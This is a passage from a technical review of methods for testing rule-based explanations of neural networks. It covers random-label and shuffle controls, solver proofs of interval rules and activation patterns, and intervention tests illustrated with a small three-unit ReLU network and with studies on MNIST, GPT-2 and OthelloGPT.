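The network's mistakes can show whether a rule follows the network's output or the true digit. A rule for the output "7" that follows the network should match some of the images the network wrongly calls a 7, and should not match sevens the network calls something else. A rule that follows the digit should do the reverse. The most useful comparison is between the rule's recall on images the network correctly calls a 7 and its recall on images the network wrongly calls a 7.

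This check requires many misclassified images. At 98.2% accuracy, the network makes 180 errors on 10,000 test images, or about 18 for each digit it outputs. A rule for 7 with a recall of 0.123 would match about two of those 18 if it matched errors at the same rate as other images the network calls a 7. It would probably match fewer, because errors tend to be borderline cases and a narrow box covers typical cases. Running the check on local rules therefore requires pooling many rules or collecting more errors.

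Many published tests cannot show whether a rule predicts the network's output or the correct label. Formica and colleagues removed misclassified images before learning their rules, then scored the rules against the dataset's labels. They reasonably note that mistakes make up at most 4% of cases on MNIST and hardly change the results, but these are the only cases where the label and the output differ. Prophecy can instead label each input with the class the network predicts, which is the right setting for explaining an output.

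Passing the check still does not prove that a rule is faithful to the model. On the three-unit network's data, a rule about $b$ would match the same mistakes as the equivalent rule about $a$.

### Controls from the study of probes

Probes have the same problem, since a probe can do well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the internal vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Because the tags are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one.

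On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on random tags. A probe with a hidden layer of its own reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Judged by accuracy on the real task, the two are equally good, but the larger probe could have memorised most of its answers. Hewitt and Liang also tried an untrained layer, which took ELMo's word vectors as its input but had random weights:

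| Layer | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Larger probe: accuracy | Larger probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| First | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| Second | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

The untrained layer's accuracy is within a percentage point of the trained layers', so high accuracy is very weak evidence that a layer has learned anything about parts of speech. The first layer is slightly more accurate than the second but less selective, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words. Choosing a layer for an interval rule by precision alone could likewise favour a less selective layer.

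Both controls would be easy to apply to interval rules, but neither McMillan nor Gopinath and colleagues report them. For the untrained control, we would record activations from a copy of the network with random weights, then learn rules on them that predict the trained network's outputs. If these rules are about as precise as the originals, with similar recall and length, the original rules' precision is not evidence about what the trained layer computes.

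If every image gets its own random label, no rule can do better than chance on new images. Precision on the training images is still informative, because it measures how good a rule the search can find in noise. Rules with a few conditions should have low training precision, while NeuroLogic's 1,636 conjunctions per digit could memorise many of the labels. Hewitt and Liang found something comparable with probes when they shrank the larger probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10. Its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6, and its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

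A good control keeps the suspected shortcut and randomises everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly after a hidden state from its written reasoning is inserted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among the states at each position, which leaves every position's success rate unchanged. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, with average AUROC margins of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

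An interval rule may use the true class as a shortcut for predicting the network's output. The equivalent control would be to shuffle the network's outputs among images of the same true class and learn the rule again. Shuffling preserves the network's accuracy on each class but assigns its mistakes to random images in that class. If the real rule is no more precise than the one learned from shuffled outputs, it has probably picked up only the class. With a network that is 98.2% accurate, the two rules' precision can differ by at most about 1.8 percentage points, so this comparison also needs a lot of data. A rule could also be more precise than the control just because it matches clearly written sevens, which the network rarely gets wrong.

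*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that using random-label controls to choose probes with high selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, which are not necessarily the ones that reveal what the model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights, so control accuracy must depend on the representation as well as the probe's capacity. These are good reasons not to rank methods by selectivity, but the control can still show that a method could have reached its score by memorising. Barez and colleagues interpret low selectivity in this cautious way, as meaning that we cannot tell whether the probe relied on spurious features.

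*Cosine Misleads* (2026) used the control in the same way, on probes trained to read the answers to multiple-choice questions from two positions inside vision-language models. In all five models tested, selectivity was above 25 points at one position and below 10 at the other. The test had only 191 questions, so a few points of selectivity could be due to chance.

### Other rules that do as well

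A rule can pass all the earlier tests even though a rule on different units may do just as well. To check, one can remove the first rule's units from the list of candidates, learn a second rule with the same settings, and compare the two on the same fresh inputs. If the second rule is equally precise, with similar recall and length, the first was not the only possible account of the prediction. The number of times this can be repeated before the rules get clearly worse gives a rough idea of how many accounts the data allow.

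McMillan did not try this, but his results make rival rules seem likely. If three of 4,732 units are enough for 98% precision, three others may well be enough too. In the three-unit network, removing $b$ leaves two equally precise rules, one about $a$ and one about $c$.

The first rule may be right even if it has a rival, since a network can use two copies of the same information. A rule may also lack a rival because its unit summarises ten others, so that removing the unit could make every remaining rule worse even if the unit has no effect on the output.

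Learned rules can also vary between runs on the same network. Pinconschi and colleagues found that Prophecy's results varied until they fixed the random seed of its decision tree. The tree learner considers units in random order, so when several splits are equally good, the seed can determine which unit appears in the rule. Prophecy now has an option to set the seed, which makes the result reproducible but hides other rules that fitted equally well. For an explanation, running many seeds and reporting how often each unit appears would be more informative.

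Retraining the network changes the rules' recall much more than their precision. Formica and colleagues retrained one lymphoma network on five splits of the data. The rules' average test recall ranged from 67% to 90%, while their precision stayed between 97.5% and 99.7%. On MNIST, with seven splits, recall varied by 10 points and precision by 0.2. The researchers accepted only rules with perfect training precision, so precision had little room to vary and can stay the same even when the rules cover very different parts of a class.

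*Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) reports a similar lack of agreement between networks in a study of feature attribution. The study trained several image networks to predict how authentic people judge AI-generated images to be. For most of the better architectures, maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions were fairly stable after retraining, but the maps agreed only weakly between architectures that predicted about equally well. Networks based on the VGG architecture had mainly learned to track image quality, which correlates with perceived authenticity. These results concern different networks and a different kind of explanation, but they support the same caution that good prediction does not show which features produced it.

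### When the data change

A rule's precision depends on the network and the distribution of inputs, so it can change even when the rule and the network stay the same. The simplest cause is a change in how common each class is. Suppose a rule for "7" has a precision of 98% when the network outputs 7 on 10% of inputs. If that share falls to 1%, and the rule still matches the same proportion of inputs the network labels 7 and the same proportion of all other inputs, its precision drops to about 82%.

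Similarly, in Prophecy's test on CLIP, misclassified images made up 14% of the training images but 33% of the test images. This change alone would have lowered the precision of a rule for correct answers that matched images at random from 86% to 67%. The real rule's precision fell from 100% to 67%, so the change accounts for part of the drop, and overfitting probably accounts for the rest.

A change in correlations can reduce a rule's precision more. For example, the precision of the rule about $b$ halved once $x_1$ and $x_2$ varied independently. McMillan's tests could not detect such a weakness because his new images came from the same source as the old ones. Pinconschi and colleagues similarly note that monitors like Prophecy apply mainly to inputs that follow the training distribution.

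The best test is therefore a dataset in which someone has deliberately broken the suspected correlation. For a chest X-ray network, this could be a set of images from a hospital that uses different markings. Precision should be reported separately for each source, since an average can hide a failure in one. Even so, the rule about the unused unit $c$ would pass any such test, because it holds for every input.

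## Proving that a rule holds for every input in a region

Testing a rule on new inputs cannot prove that it has no exceptions, no matter how many inputs it matches without an error. A solver can sometimes prove this because it analyzes all the inputs in a region at once instead of sampling them.

### How a solver checks a rule

To check a rule, we use the solver to search for a counterexample. We give it the network's equations, the range of allowed inputs, the rule's bounds, and the negation of the rule's output as constraints. If the solver finds values that satisfy all of them, the rule is false. If it proves that no such values exist, the rule is true for every allowed input.

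In the three-unit network, the answer is "yes" when $a-0.5$ is positive, so an exception to "$b$ at least 0.6" has to satisfy

$$0\le x_1\le1,\quad 0\le x_2\le1,\quad a=\max(0,x_1),\quad b=\max(0,x_2)\ge0.6,\quad a-0.5\le0.$$

These constraints require $x_2$ to be at least 0.6 and $x_1$ to be at most 0.5. No constraint relates the two inputs, so (0.2, 0.9) is a solution and the rule is false.

For "$c$ at least 0.1", we replace the condition on $b$ with $c=\max(0,x_1-0.6)\ge0.1$. A ReLU consists of two linear pieces, so the solver can treat each piece as a separate case:

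- If $c$ is off, it equals 0, which contradicts $c\ge0.1$.
- If $c$ is on, it equals $x_1-0.6$, so $x_1$ is at least 0.7. Then $a$ is also at least 0.7 and the score is at least 0.2, which contradicts $a-0.5\le0$.

Neither case allows an exception, so the rule is true for every input in the square.

With 50 ReLU units, there could be $2^{50}$ combinations of cases, or about a million billion. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes how modern solvers avoid checking most of them by using a method called branch and bound. The solver first looks for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a lower bound on the gap between the stated class's score and the best rival score. A positive bound proves that the rule holds. Otherwise, the solver picks a ReLU that could still be on or off, splits the problem into two cases, and repeats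 these steps for each. In the example above, the range of $x_1$ from 0 to 1 only limits the score to between −0.5 and 0.5, which doesn't show whether the rule holds, but a single split on $c$ does.

The problem is NP-hard, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Users therefore set a time limit, so a check can end without an answer.

The answer also depends on which inputs we allow. If we allow only inputs with $x_1=x_2$, as in the small network's data, then a high $b$ forces a high $a$, and the solver proves the rule about $b$ too. For an image network, if we allow every combination of pixel values, a counterexample may be noise that the network will never receive. A claim to have proved a rule therefore means little without a description of the region.

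Most proofs also concern a slightly idealised network. Kolárik and colleagues use exact real arithmetic because computers' rounded numbers are much harder to reason about.

### What Prophecy proves

For each class, Prophecy takes the rule with the most supporting training inputs and checks it with Marabou, a solver for neural networks. It runs a separate query for each rival class. But these queries do not cover every input that satisfies the rule. Prophecy first records the lowest and highest values that each input feature takes on the supporting inputs, and does the same for every unit in the layer, including units that the rule does not mention. It then makes up to three passes:

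1. Let the input features and the units vary within these ranges.
2. If a query finds a counterexample or times out, keep the input ranges but fix every unit in the layer to its value on one supporting input.
3. If that fails too, fix the input as well.

The third pass has to succeed, because it only checks whether the network gives the output it has already given on that input. In an ordinary feed-forward network, the second pass has to succeed too. The activations of one layer determine the output, so once they are all fixed to values that produced a 5, no counterexample can exist. Only the first pass can show anything new about the rule. A reader who doesn't know which pass succeeded cannot tell whether "proved" refers to a region or a single point.

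The first pass can succeed even when the rule is false. In the small network's data, the inputs that support "$b$ at least 0.6" have $x_1=x_2$, both between 0.6 and 1, so Prophecy's ranges would also require $x_1$ and $a$ to be at least 0.6. These extra bounds are not part of the rule, but the proof succeeds because they keep the score at 0.1 or higher. The rule is false because the input (0.2, 0.9) satisfies it and gets a "no".

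Gopinath and colleagues report the outcome for only two rules, both from the digit network, so there is no meaningful success rate for the first pass:

| Rule | Layer | Result of the first pass | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| digit 5 | last | proved against all nine rivals | 15 seconds |
| digit 2 | second to last | proved against 4 to 9, timed out for 0, 1 and 3 | 20 minutes for the whole process |

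The success with the 5 is unsurprising because its rule nearly restates the output. The rule's bounds already put the score for 5 above that of every other digit except 9, so eight of the nine queries only require comparing two numbers. The partial proof for the 2 is more informative because it covers a layer where the answer is less obvious. Within the recorded ranges, the network never scores a digit from 4 to 9 above the 2.

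A solver also cannot prove that a prediction is correct if nobody can specify the correct answer. Gopinath and colleagues had this problem with a network that predicts the noise made by an aerofoil. They had learned rules for predictions with an error below 0.192, but the true noise level is unknown for most possible inputs. So they instead set up a check that the output stays within 0.192 of the range of outputs on the supporting inputs. A network could pass this check and still be wrong on many inputs.

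### Minimal activation patterns

Prophecy takes a rule from a decision tree and then tries to prove it. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, use the solver to decide which conditions a rule needs. Their activation patterns can constrain hidden units in any layer, and each of the three possible states is an interval:

$$\text{off}=[0,0],\qquad \text{on}=(0,\infty),\qquad \text{free}=[0,\infty).$$

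They start with a pattern learned from the inputs of one class. A unit's state in the pattern is "on" if at least a share $\delta$ of these inputs turn it on, "off" if at least that share leave it off, and "free" otherwise. Their basic algorithm, Coarsen, then removes conditions:

1. Ask the solver to prove that every input with this pattern gets the stated class. If the proof fails, stop without a result.
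2. Set one unit to "free" and try the proof again.
3. If the proof still succeeds, leave the unit free. Otherwise, restore its condition.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other unit.

No condition can be removed from the final pattern without losing the proof. The pattern may not be the shortest possible, though, and removing conditions in a different order can produce a different pattern.

Coarsen needs about one solver call per unit, which is slow for large networks. A faster version frees random groups of units together. If the final pattern has $s$ conditions and each is kept in a round with probability $e^{-1/s}$, all $s$ are kept with probability $1/e$, or about 37%. For a network with $N$ units, this reduces the number of calls from order $N$ to order $s\log N$. A third version uses adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the network switches its answer. It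 collects the units whose states in these examples conflict with the pattern, and calls the solver only at the end.

Removing conditions lets a pattern cover more inputs. Geng and colleagues illustrate this with ACAS Xu, a system of networks that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They looked at the region of a head-on encounter in which the network advises a weak left turn:

| What the proof covers | Share of the region |
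|---|---|
| small neighbourhoods of three points | 4.23% |
| a separate pattern for each of the three points | 7.64% |
| one pattern learned from the three points together | 10.61% |
| one pattern learned from the whole region | 26.36% |
| the same pattern after removing conditions | 32.43% |

Most of the gain comes from learning the pattern from more inputs, since a unit becomes free when its state differs across those inputs. Removing conditions then enlarges the covered area by about a quarter, but two-thirds of the region is still uncovered.

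Geng and colleagues also report that minimal patterns need a much smaller fraction of the units than earlier patterns did, and that the verified regions are several orders of magnitude larger. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because in a space with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel in an MNIST image, stretching a region by 1% in every direction multiplies its volume by about 2,400.

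They also accept a weaker proof, which covers only inputs that match the pattern and lie close to one reference input. They note that such a proof is always possible if the neighbourhood is small enough, so here too the size of the region matters more than the fact that the rule was verified.

### Does a minimal pattern identify causes?

Geng and colleagues suggest that minimal patterns reveal "potential causal links" between units and the network's robustness, and that they show which units are responsible for its robust predictions. The three-unit network is a good test of this idea because we know that only $a$ affects the score.

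With $\delta$ set to 0.8, the initial pattern has all three units on, because $a$ and $b$ are on for every "yes" input in the data and $c$ is on for 80% of them. The solver can prove this pattern, because $c$ is on only if $x_1$ is above 0.6. Coarsen can then free $a$ and $b$, since "$c$ is on" is enough by itself. It cannot free $c$, because $a$ and $b$ are also on at (0.3, 0.3), where the answer is "no".

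The order of removal makes no difference because the only minimal pattern is "$c$ is on", even though the network does not use $c$ to compute its answer. Geng and colleagues call a unit essential if it has a condition in a minimal pattern, so by their definition $c$ is essential and $a$ is not. Adversarial examples lead to the same mistake. Changing (0.8, 0.8) to (0.4, 0.8) switches the answer to "no" and turns $c$ off, while $a$ and $b$ stay on.

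Dropping the condition on $c$ admits new inputs with a lower $x_1$, and these inputs also have a lower $a$, so $c$ is not the only unit that changes. The failed proof shows that the condition on $c$ was excluding inputs with a different answer, but a condition on $c$ can do that even if $c$ is only correlated with the answer and does not cause it.

A pattern that uses only on/off states could not rely on $a$ instead, and thresholds would help only partly. If we start from "$a$ at least 0.6 and $c$ at least 0.1", either condition alone is enough for the proof, so the algorithm keeps whichever one it tries to remove second.

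Geng and colleagues have no proof for VGG-19, a large image classifier, because the network is too big for current solvers. Instead, they estimated its essential units from adversarial examples and used a modified form of Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps of important image regions, to show that the units capture recognisable features. They consider this strong evidence that the units may explain the network's robustness. But clear heat maps can't replace a proof, and even a proof would not show that the units affect the output.

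### Proofs about inputs

Other researchers avoid the choice of hidden units by proving rules about the input features. Labbaf and colleagues' exact interpolants, which they call space explanations, are quick to compute on small networks:

| Dataset | Input features | Hidden units | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| heart attack risk | 13 | 50 | 0.04 seconds |
| obesity | 15 | 40, in three layers | about 0.3 seconds |
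| MNIST digits | 784 | 200 | about 10 seconds |

An explanation that can take any shape can cover many more inputs than one limited to intervals. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues compare the two in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, using the earlier example with three features between 0 and 4 and two hidden units. The condition $x_1+x_3\ge4$ guarantees class 1 and covers half of the input space. Their example of an interval explanation requires $x_1\ge1$ and $x_3\ge3$, and covers 19%. No box inside the region $x_1+x_3\ge4$ can cover more than 25% of the input space.

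However, boxes are easier to read. On the heart data, Labbaf and colleagues' space explanations contained 51 inequalities on average, while interval explanations contained about nine. The interval method was slower, making 40 solver calls and taking about half a second per explanation. Removing every unnecessary inequality reduced the space explanations to about four each, but took 17 seconds.

Depth is a bigger obstacle, because this direct method always timed out when Kolárik and colleagues applied it to networks with more than four hidden layers. They found two ways to use the hidden units' on/off states on $x_0$, the input being explained.

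The first approach is to fix each hidden unit's state (on or off), so that the solver considers only one state per unit, and add these states to the explanation as conditions. In the example with two hidden units, the input (1, 1, 3) turns the first unit on and the second off, so fixing both adds the conditions $2x_1+x_3>0$ and $x_2\le x_1+x_3$. The second condition alone guarantees class 1, so the first is unnecessary. Fixing adds a condition for each unit whether or not the output depends on that unit, so the resulting activation pattern is not a list of the units that matter.

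The second way is to guide the solver. It still considers both states of each unit, but first tries the state the unit has at $x_0$, working through the network layer by layer. This can save time and does not affect whether the explanation is correct. A hybrid method fixes most units and guides the solver on those that switch state between $x_0$ and a nearby adversarial example.

Kolárik and colleagues tested the methods on image networks with up to 14 hidden layers and medical networks with up to eight, all with 50 units per layer. They explained 100 inputs per dataset and allowed 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. Fixing every unit worked best on the medical data and on traffic signs, but often timed out on the deeper networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The hybrid was usually the best or second-best method. Timeouts became more common with 200 units per layer.

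Fixing the states also produced broader explanations, even though it adds conditions. On heart networks with one to four layers, every explanation found by guiding alone lay entirely inside the corresponding explanation found by fixing all units. Kolárik and colleagues attribute this to simpler constraints, from which the interpolation algorithm can generalise more easily. If so, the breadth of an explanation depends on the limits of the algorithm as well as the behaviour of the network.

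De Palma and colleagues have applied verified explanations to much larger networks. Their method builds a group of pixels that can all change by up to a set amount without affecting the prediction. It keeps adding pixels as long as the solver can prove that no combination of these changes switches the output. The remaining pixels form the explanation.

| Network | ReLU units | Average time per MNIST image |
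|---|---|---|
| two hidden layers of 10 | 20 | 21 seconds |
| two hidden layers of 50 | 100 | 48 seconds |
| 3-layer convolutional | about 25,000 | 10 minutes |
| 7-layer convolutional | about 230,000 | 74 minutes |

The permitted change differs between rows, and the last row is an average over only three images. De Palma and colleagues also trained the convolutional networks with methods meant to make robustness easier to prove, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to verify.

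Solver timeouts can make these explanations misleading. The standard method adds a pixel to the explanation whenever the solver fails to prove that it can be left out, even if the solver only ran out of time. On the largest network, this method took four hours per image and returned 452 of the 784 pixels on average. All 452 were included because of timeouts, not because the solver had found counterexamples, so a reader could easily assume without evidence that the network relied on them.

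De Palma and colleagues instead label these pixels as unknown and let them vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same images, they found counterexamples for an average of 207 pixels and labeled an average of 249 as unknown.

### Every input or every activation vector

Any combination of allowed feature values is a possible input, so a box over input features contains nothing that cannot occur. A box over hidden units can contain activation vectors that no input produces. A claim that a hidden-layer rule is sufficient for an output can therefore mean two things. Let $h(x)$ be the layer's activations and $g$ the rest of the network, so that $f(x)=g(h(x))$. The rule may be sufficient for every input,

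$$\forall x:\ h(x)\in B\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=y,$$

or for every activation vector in the box,

$$\forall h\in B:\ g(h)=y.$$

The second claim is stronger. If every vector in the box leads to $y$, then so does every input whose activations fall in the box. To check it, we remove the equations for the earlier layers from the solver's constraints and let the layer's units vary independently. The three rules for "yes" then give these results:

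| Rule | Every input? | Every activation vector? |
|---|---|---|
| $b$ at least 0.6 | no: (0.2, 0.9) | no: $a=0$, $b=0.6$, $c=0$ |
| $c$ at least 0.1 | yes | no: $a=0$, $b=0$, $c=0.1$ |
| $a$ at least 0.6 | yes | yes |

The proof for "$c$ at least 0.1" needed the fact that $x_1$ determines both $c$ and $a$. If we remove the equations for the first step, $a$ can be zero while $c$ is high. The proof for the rule about $a$ doesn't need those equations, because the score is at least 0.1 whatever $b$ and $c$ are.

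With this stronger kind of proof, minimal rules do identify causes. Suppose a rule is sufficient for every activation vector, but stops being sufficient if we drop the bounds on unit $i$. Then some vector $h'$ satisfies the remaining bounds but leads to an output other than $y$. Changing only unit $i$ in $h'$ to satisfy its old bounds gives a vector in the original box, whose output must be $y$. This change to unit $i$ alone changes the output, so the later layers must respond to that unit.

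The same argument works for input features, where the two kinds of proof are equivalent, but not for Geng and colleagues' patterns. Their proofs cover only activation vectors that an input can produce, and changing one unit may give a vector that no input produces.

Even with the stronger proof, the vectors where a unit makes a difference may never occur in practice. Suppose the score is $\max(a,a')-0.5$ and $a'$ is always a copy of $a$. The rule "$a$ at least 0.6" is minimal and sufficient for every vector, but $a$ makes a difference only when $a'$ is low and $a$ is high, which never happens. The argument also depends on all information passing through the chosen layer. If some connections skip the layer, the values they carry must vary freely too.

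Short rules will rarely be sufficient for every activation vector. Suppose a layer of ReLU units feeds directly into the class scores, and the score for $y$ exceeds the score for a rival class by

$$m(h)=2h_1-h_2+0.5h_3-1.$$

The rule "$h_1$ at least 1" fails because a high enough $h_2$ makes $m$ negative. Adding "$h_2$ at most 0.9" fixes this, since $m$ is then at least 0.1. We can leave $h_3$ free because it can only increase $m$. In general, the rule needs an upper bound on every unit that raises any rival's score relative to $y$'s.

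With ten digits, a unit needs no upper bound only if its weight for $y$ is at least as large as its weight for each of the other nine digits. If the weights were random, about a tenth of the units would meet this condition, so a rule for a layer of 128 would need around 115 upper bounds. McMillan's rules had about three conditions on a layer of 4,732 units, so they would almost certainly fail. They could still hold for real inputs, but their success would then depend on how the earlier layers make activations vary together.

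A reasonable compromise is to let the other units vary only within their ranges on the whole dataset. In the small network, $a$ could then be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the rules about $b$ and $c$ would still fail and the rule about $a$ would still pass. The ranges must not come only from inputs that satisfy the rule, as they do in Prophecy's first pass, because such ranges allowed the false rule about $b$ to be proved.

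Gopinath and colleagues suggest splitting a hard proof that an input condition $A$ guarantees an output property into two steps. The first proves that every input satisfying $A$ produces a certain pattern in a middle layer, and the second proves that the pattern guarantees the output property. If the second step uses the stronger proof, that the pattern is sufficient for every activation vector, it involves only the later layers, and other proofs about the same output property can reuse it.

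Kolárik and colleagues' search for bounds at each layer comes closest to this standard, because every set of activations within one layer's bounds must lead to activations within the next layer's bounds, even if no input can produce it. But when they fix the units' states so that the search can finish, the proof applies to the original network only while every unit stays in the same state as on $x_0$.

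## Testing by intervention whether the network uses the named units

Short rules are rarely sufficient for every activation vector in their box, so requiring proof of sufficiency would rule out nearly every rule that a person can read. Intervention is a less demanding test. We set some activations to chosen values, run the later layers as usual, and count how often the output changes. This measures how strongly the later layers respond to the rule's units, which even high precision on ordinary inputs cannot show.

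### Three tests and a control

Let $S$ be the units in the rule and $R$ the other units in the same layer. Let $g(s,r)$ be the output of the later layers when $S$ has values $s$ and $R$ has values $r$. On input $x$, the units have activations $h_S(x)$ and $h_R(x)$, so an ordinary run outputs $g(h_S(x),h_R(x))$. Each test replaces some of these activations with ones recorded on other inputs, called donors.

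The move-out test starts from inputs $x$ that satisfy the rule and get its output $y$. It replaces the activations in $S$ with those from a donor $z$ on which these units lie outside their intervals. The quantity to report is the share of predictions lost:

$$\text{lost}=P\big(g(h_S(z),h_R(x))\neq y\big).$$

Repeating the test with one unit at a time is useful when a rule has several units, because a single unit may account for the whole effect.

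The move-in test starts from inputs $x$ on which the network gives some other output, and its donors $z$ satisfy the rule. The quantity to report is the share of predictions gained:

$$\text{gained}=P\big(g(h_S(z),h_R(x))=y\big).$$

The hold test keeps the units in $S$ at their values on an input $x$ that satisfies the rule. Every other unit takes its value from a separate, randomly chosen input, which gives a scrambled vector $r$. The quantity to report is the share of predictions kept:

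$$\text{kept}=P\big(g(h_S(x),r)=y\big).$$

This share means little unless it is compared with the same share when no unit is held. The donors also need to be separate, because if all the other units came from one input of another class, the hold test would build the same activation vectors as the move-in test. With separate donors, the hold test samples the box much more widely, so it is a rough substitute for proving that the rule is sufficient for every activation vector.

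Replacing activations can also change an output by damaging the network, so all three tests need a control. A control set contains, for each unit in $S$, a random unit from the same layer that is active about as often on the class, with a similar mean and spread. The tests are repeated on many such sets, with the same inputs and donors. Fischer and colleagues' comparison with random weights lacked this matching.

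These results are for the three-unit network, where the score is $a-0.5$. In the data, $x_1=x_2$, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The baseline for the hold test is 50%.

| Rule for "yes" | Lost | Gained | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ at least 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| $c$ at least 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| $a$ at least 0.6 | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| $a$ at least 0.3 | 100% | 71% | 71% |

The rules about $b$ and $c$ fail all three tests, even though both have perfect precision on the data and a solver can prove that the rule about $c$ holds for every input. The matched control for $a$ is $b$, which has exactly the same activations on the data but scores no better than the baseline. When the rule about $b$ is tested, $a$ is the control and scores higher than $b$.

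The last two rows show that the results also depend on where the bound lies. With a bound of 0.6, the "yes" is lost in only 83% of cases in the move-out test, because a sixth of the donors have $a$ between 0.5 and 0.6, which is outside the rule but still enough for a "yes". With a bound of 0.3, some donors in the move-in test have $a$ between 0.3 and 0.5, which satisfies the rule but isn't enough for a "yes". A bound of 0.5 would give 100% on all three tests.

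### Duplicate and backup units

Now add a fourth unit, $d=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, which is a copy of $a$, and let the score be $a+d-0.5$. The network answers "yes" when $x_1$ is above 0.25. At $x_1=0.8$, zeroing units gives:

| Units set to zero | $a$ | $d$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | yes |
| $a$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | yes |
| $d$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | yes |
| $a$ and $d$ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no |

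Zeroing one unit at a time would suggest that neither affects the answer, although together they determine it. The move-out test has the same flaw. For the rule "$a$ at least 0.6", moving $a$ out of the interval loses 0% of predictions, because $d$ is also at least 0.6 and keeps the score above zero by itself. Moving both units out, using the same donor for both, loses 42%.

The other tests catch this case. Moving $a$ into its interval turns every "no" into a "yes", and holding it there keeps 100% of the answers, compared with a baseline of 87.5%. But the move-in test can also miss a unit the network uses. If the score were $\min(a,d)-0.5$, raising $a$ alone would never produce a "yes", because $d$ would still be low.

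Both tests can even miss a unit that the network uses. Suppose the network has three copies of a unit and answers "yes" when at least two of them are above 0.5. Moving any one copy into or out of that range does not change the answer. The hold test still detects the copy, since holding it above 0.5 raises the share of "yes" answers from 50% to 75%. A low score on one test is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use a unit.

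To find duplicates, we would have to move units in groups, and McMillan's pooling layer alone has about 11 million pairs of units. A practical shortcut is to learn a rival rule without the first rule's units, then move both rules' units out of their intervals together. If moving both sets loses many predictions but moving either set alone loses few, each set can substitute for the other.

Backup units are harder to spot because they output zero until another unit is changed. Suppose we replace $d$ with a unit in a second hidden layer, $e=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, and make the score $a+e-0.5$. On the data, $b$ equals $a$, so $e$ is always zero and $a$ alone determines the predictions. But if we lower $a$, then $e$ rises by the same amount and the score stays at $b-0.5$. The move-out test again loses 0% of predictions for "$a$ at least 0.6". Liu and Chen (2026) mention in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*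 that this kind of self-repair complicates any method that reasons about effects in later layers.

### Experiments on neurons and rules

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) directly tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, checking separately what the neurons respond to and what they do. To check what they respond to, the researchers took 300 neurons whose labels had scored well on GPT-4's own assessment and recorded their activations on new sentences. Only 64% of the phrases that fitted a label activated its neuron, and the labels covered only half of the phrases that activated their neurons. One neuron with a label about small or minor changes was just as active for big or major ones.

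To test what neurons do, the researchers swapped activations between prompts. In their hypothetical example, the prompt is "The year after 2023 is", but the chosen neurons get the values they have for the year 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. The test is strict because only one new answer counts as a success. The actual tasks included naming a country's capital and putting a verb into the past tense. The researchers used 256 pairs of prompts for each task and compared three ways of choosing the neurons: by label, at random, and by how well a neuron's activation tracked the relevant words.

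Choosing neurons by label was mostly no better than choosing them at random, but choosing by activation worked far better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the words best accounted for 80% of the effect. This is mildly encouraging for interval rules, since their units are also chosen by recorded activations. However, the effect required hundreds of neurons. Swapping a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour on any task tested, so a rule about three neurons would probably fail the move-in test in such a model.

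Results have been better for neurons in a smaller network, OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the board. In layer 5, the trees explained over 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A path through a tree gives a rule such as "this square is empty, the next one is the opponent's, and the one after that is mine", a pattern that makes the empty square a legal move.

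These rules predict a neuron's activation from the input, so they describe only what the neuron responds to, whereas an interval rule predicts the output from the activations of units. To test what the neurons do, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column, either of which makes the square a legal move. They then zeroed the neurons whose trees matched one of the patterns. If the neurons do what their rules suggest, the probability the model gives the move should fall in positions where only that pattern makes it legal (the target), and fall much less where only the other pattern does (the control).

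| Effect on the square | Target, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

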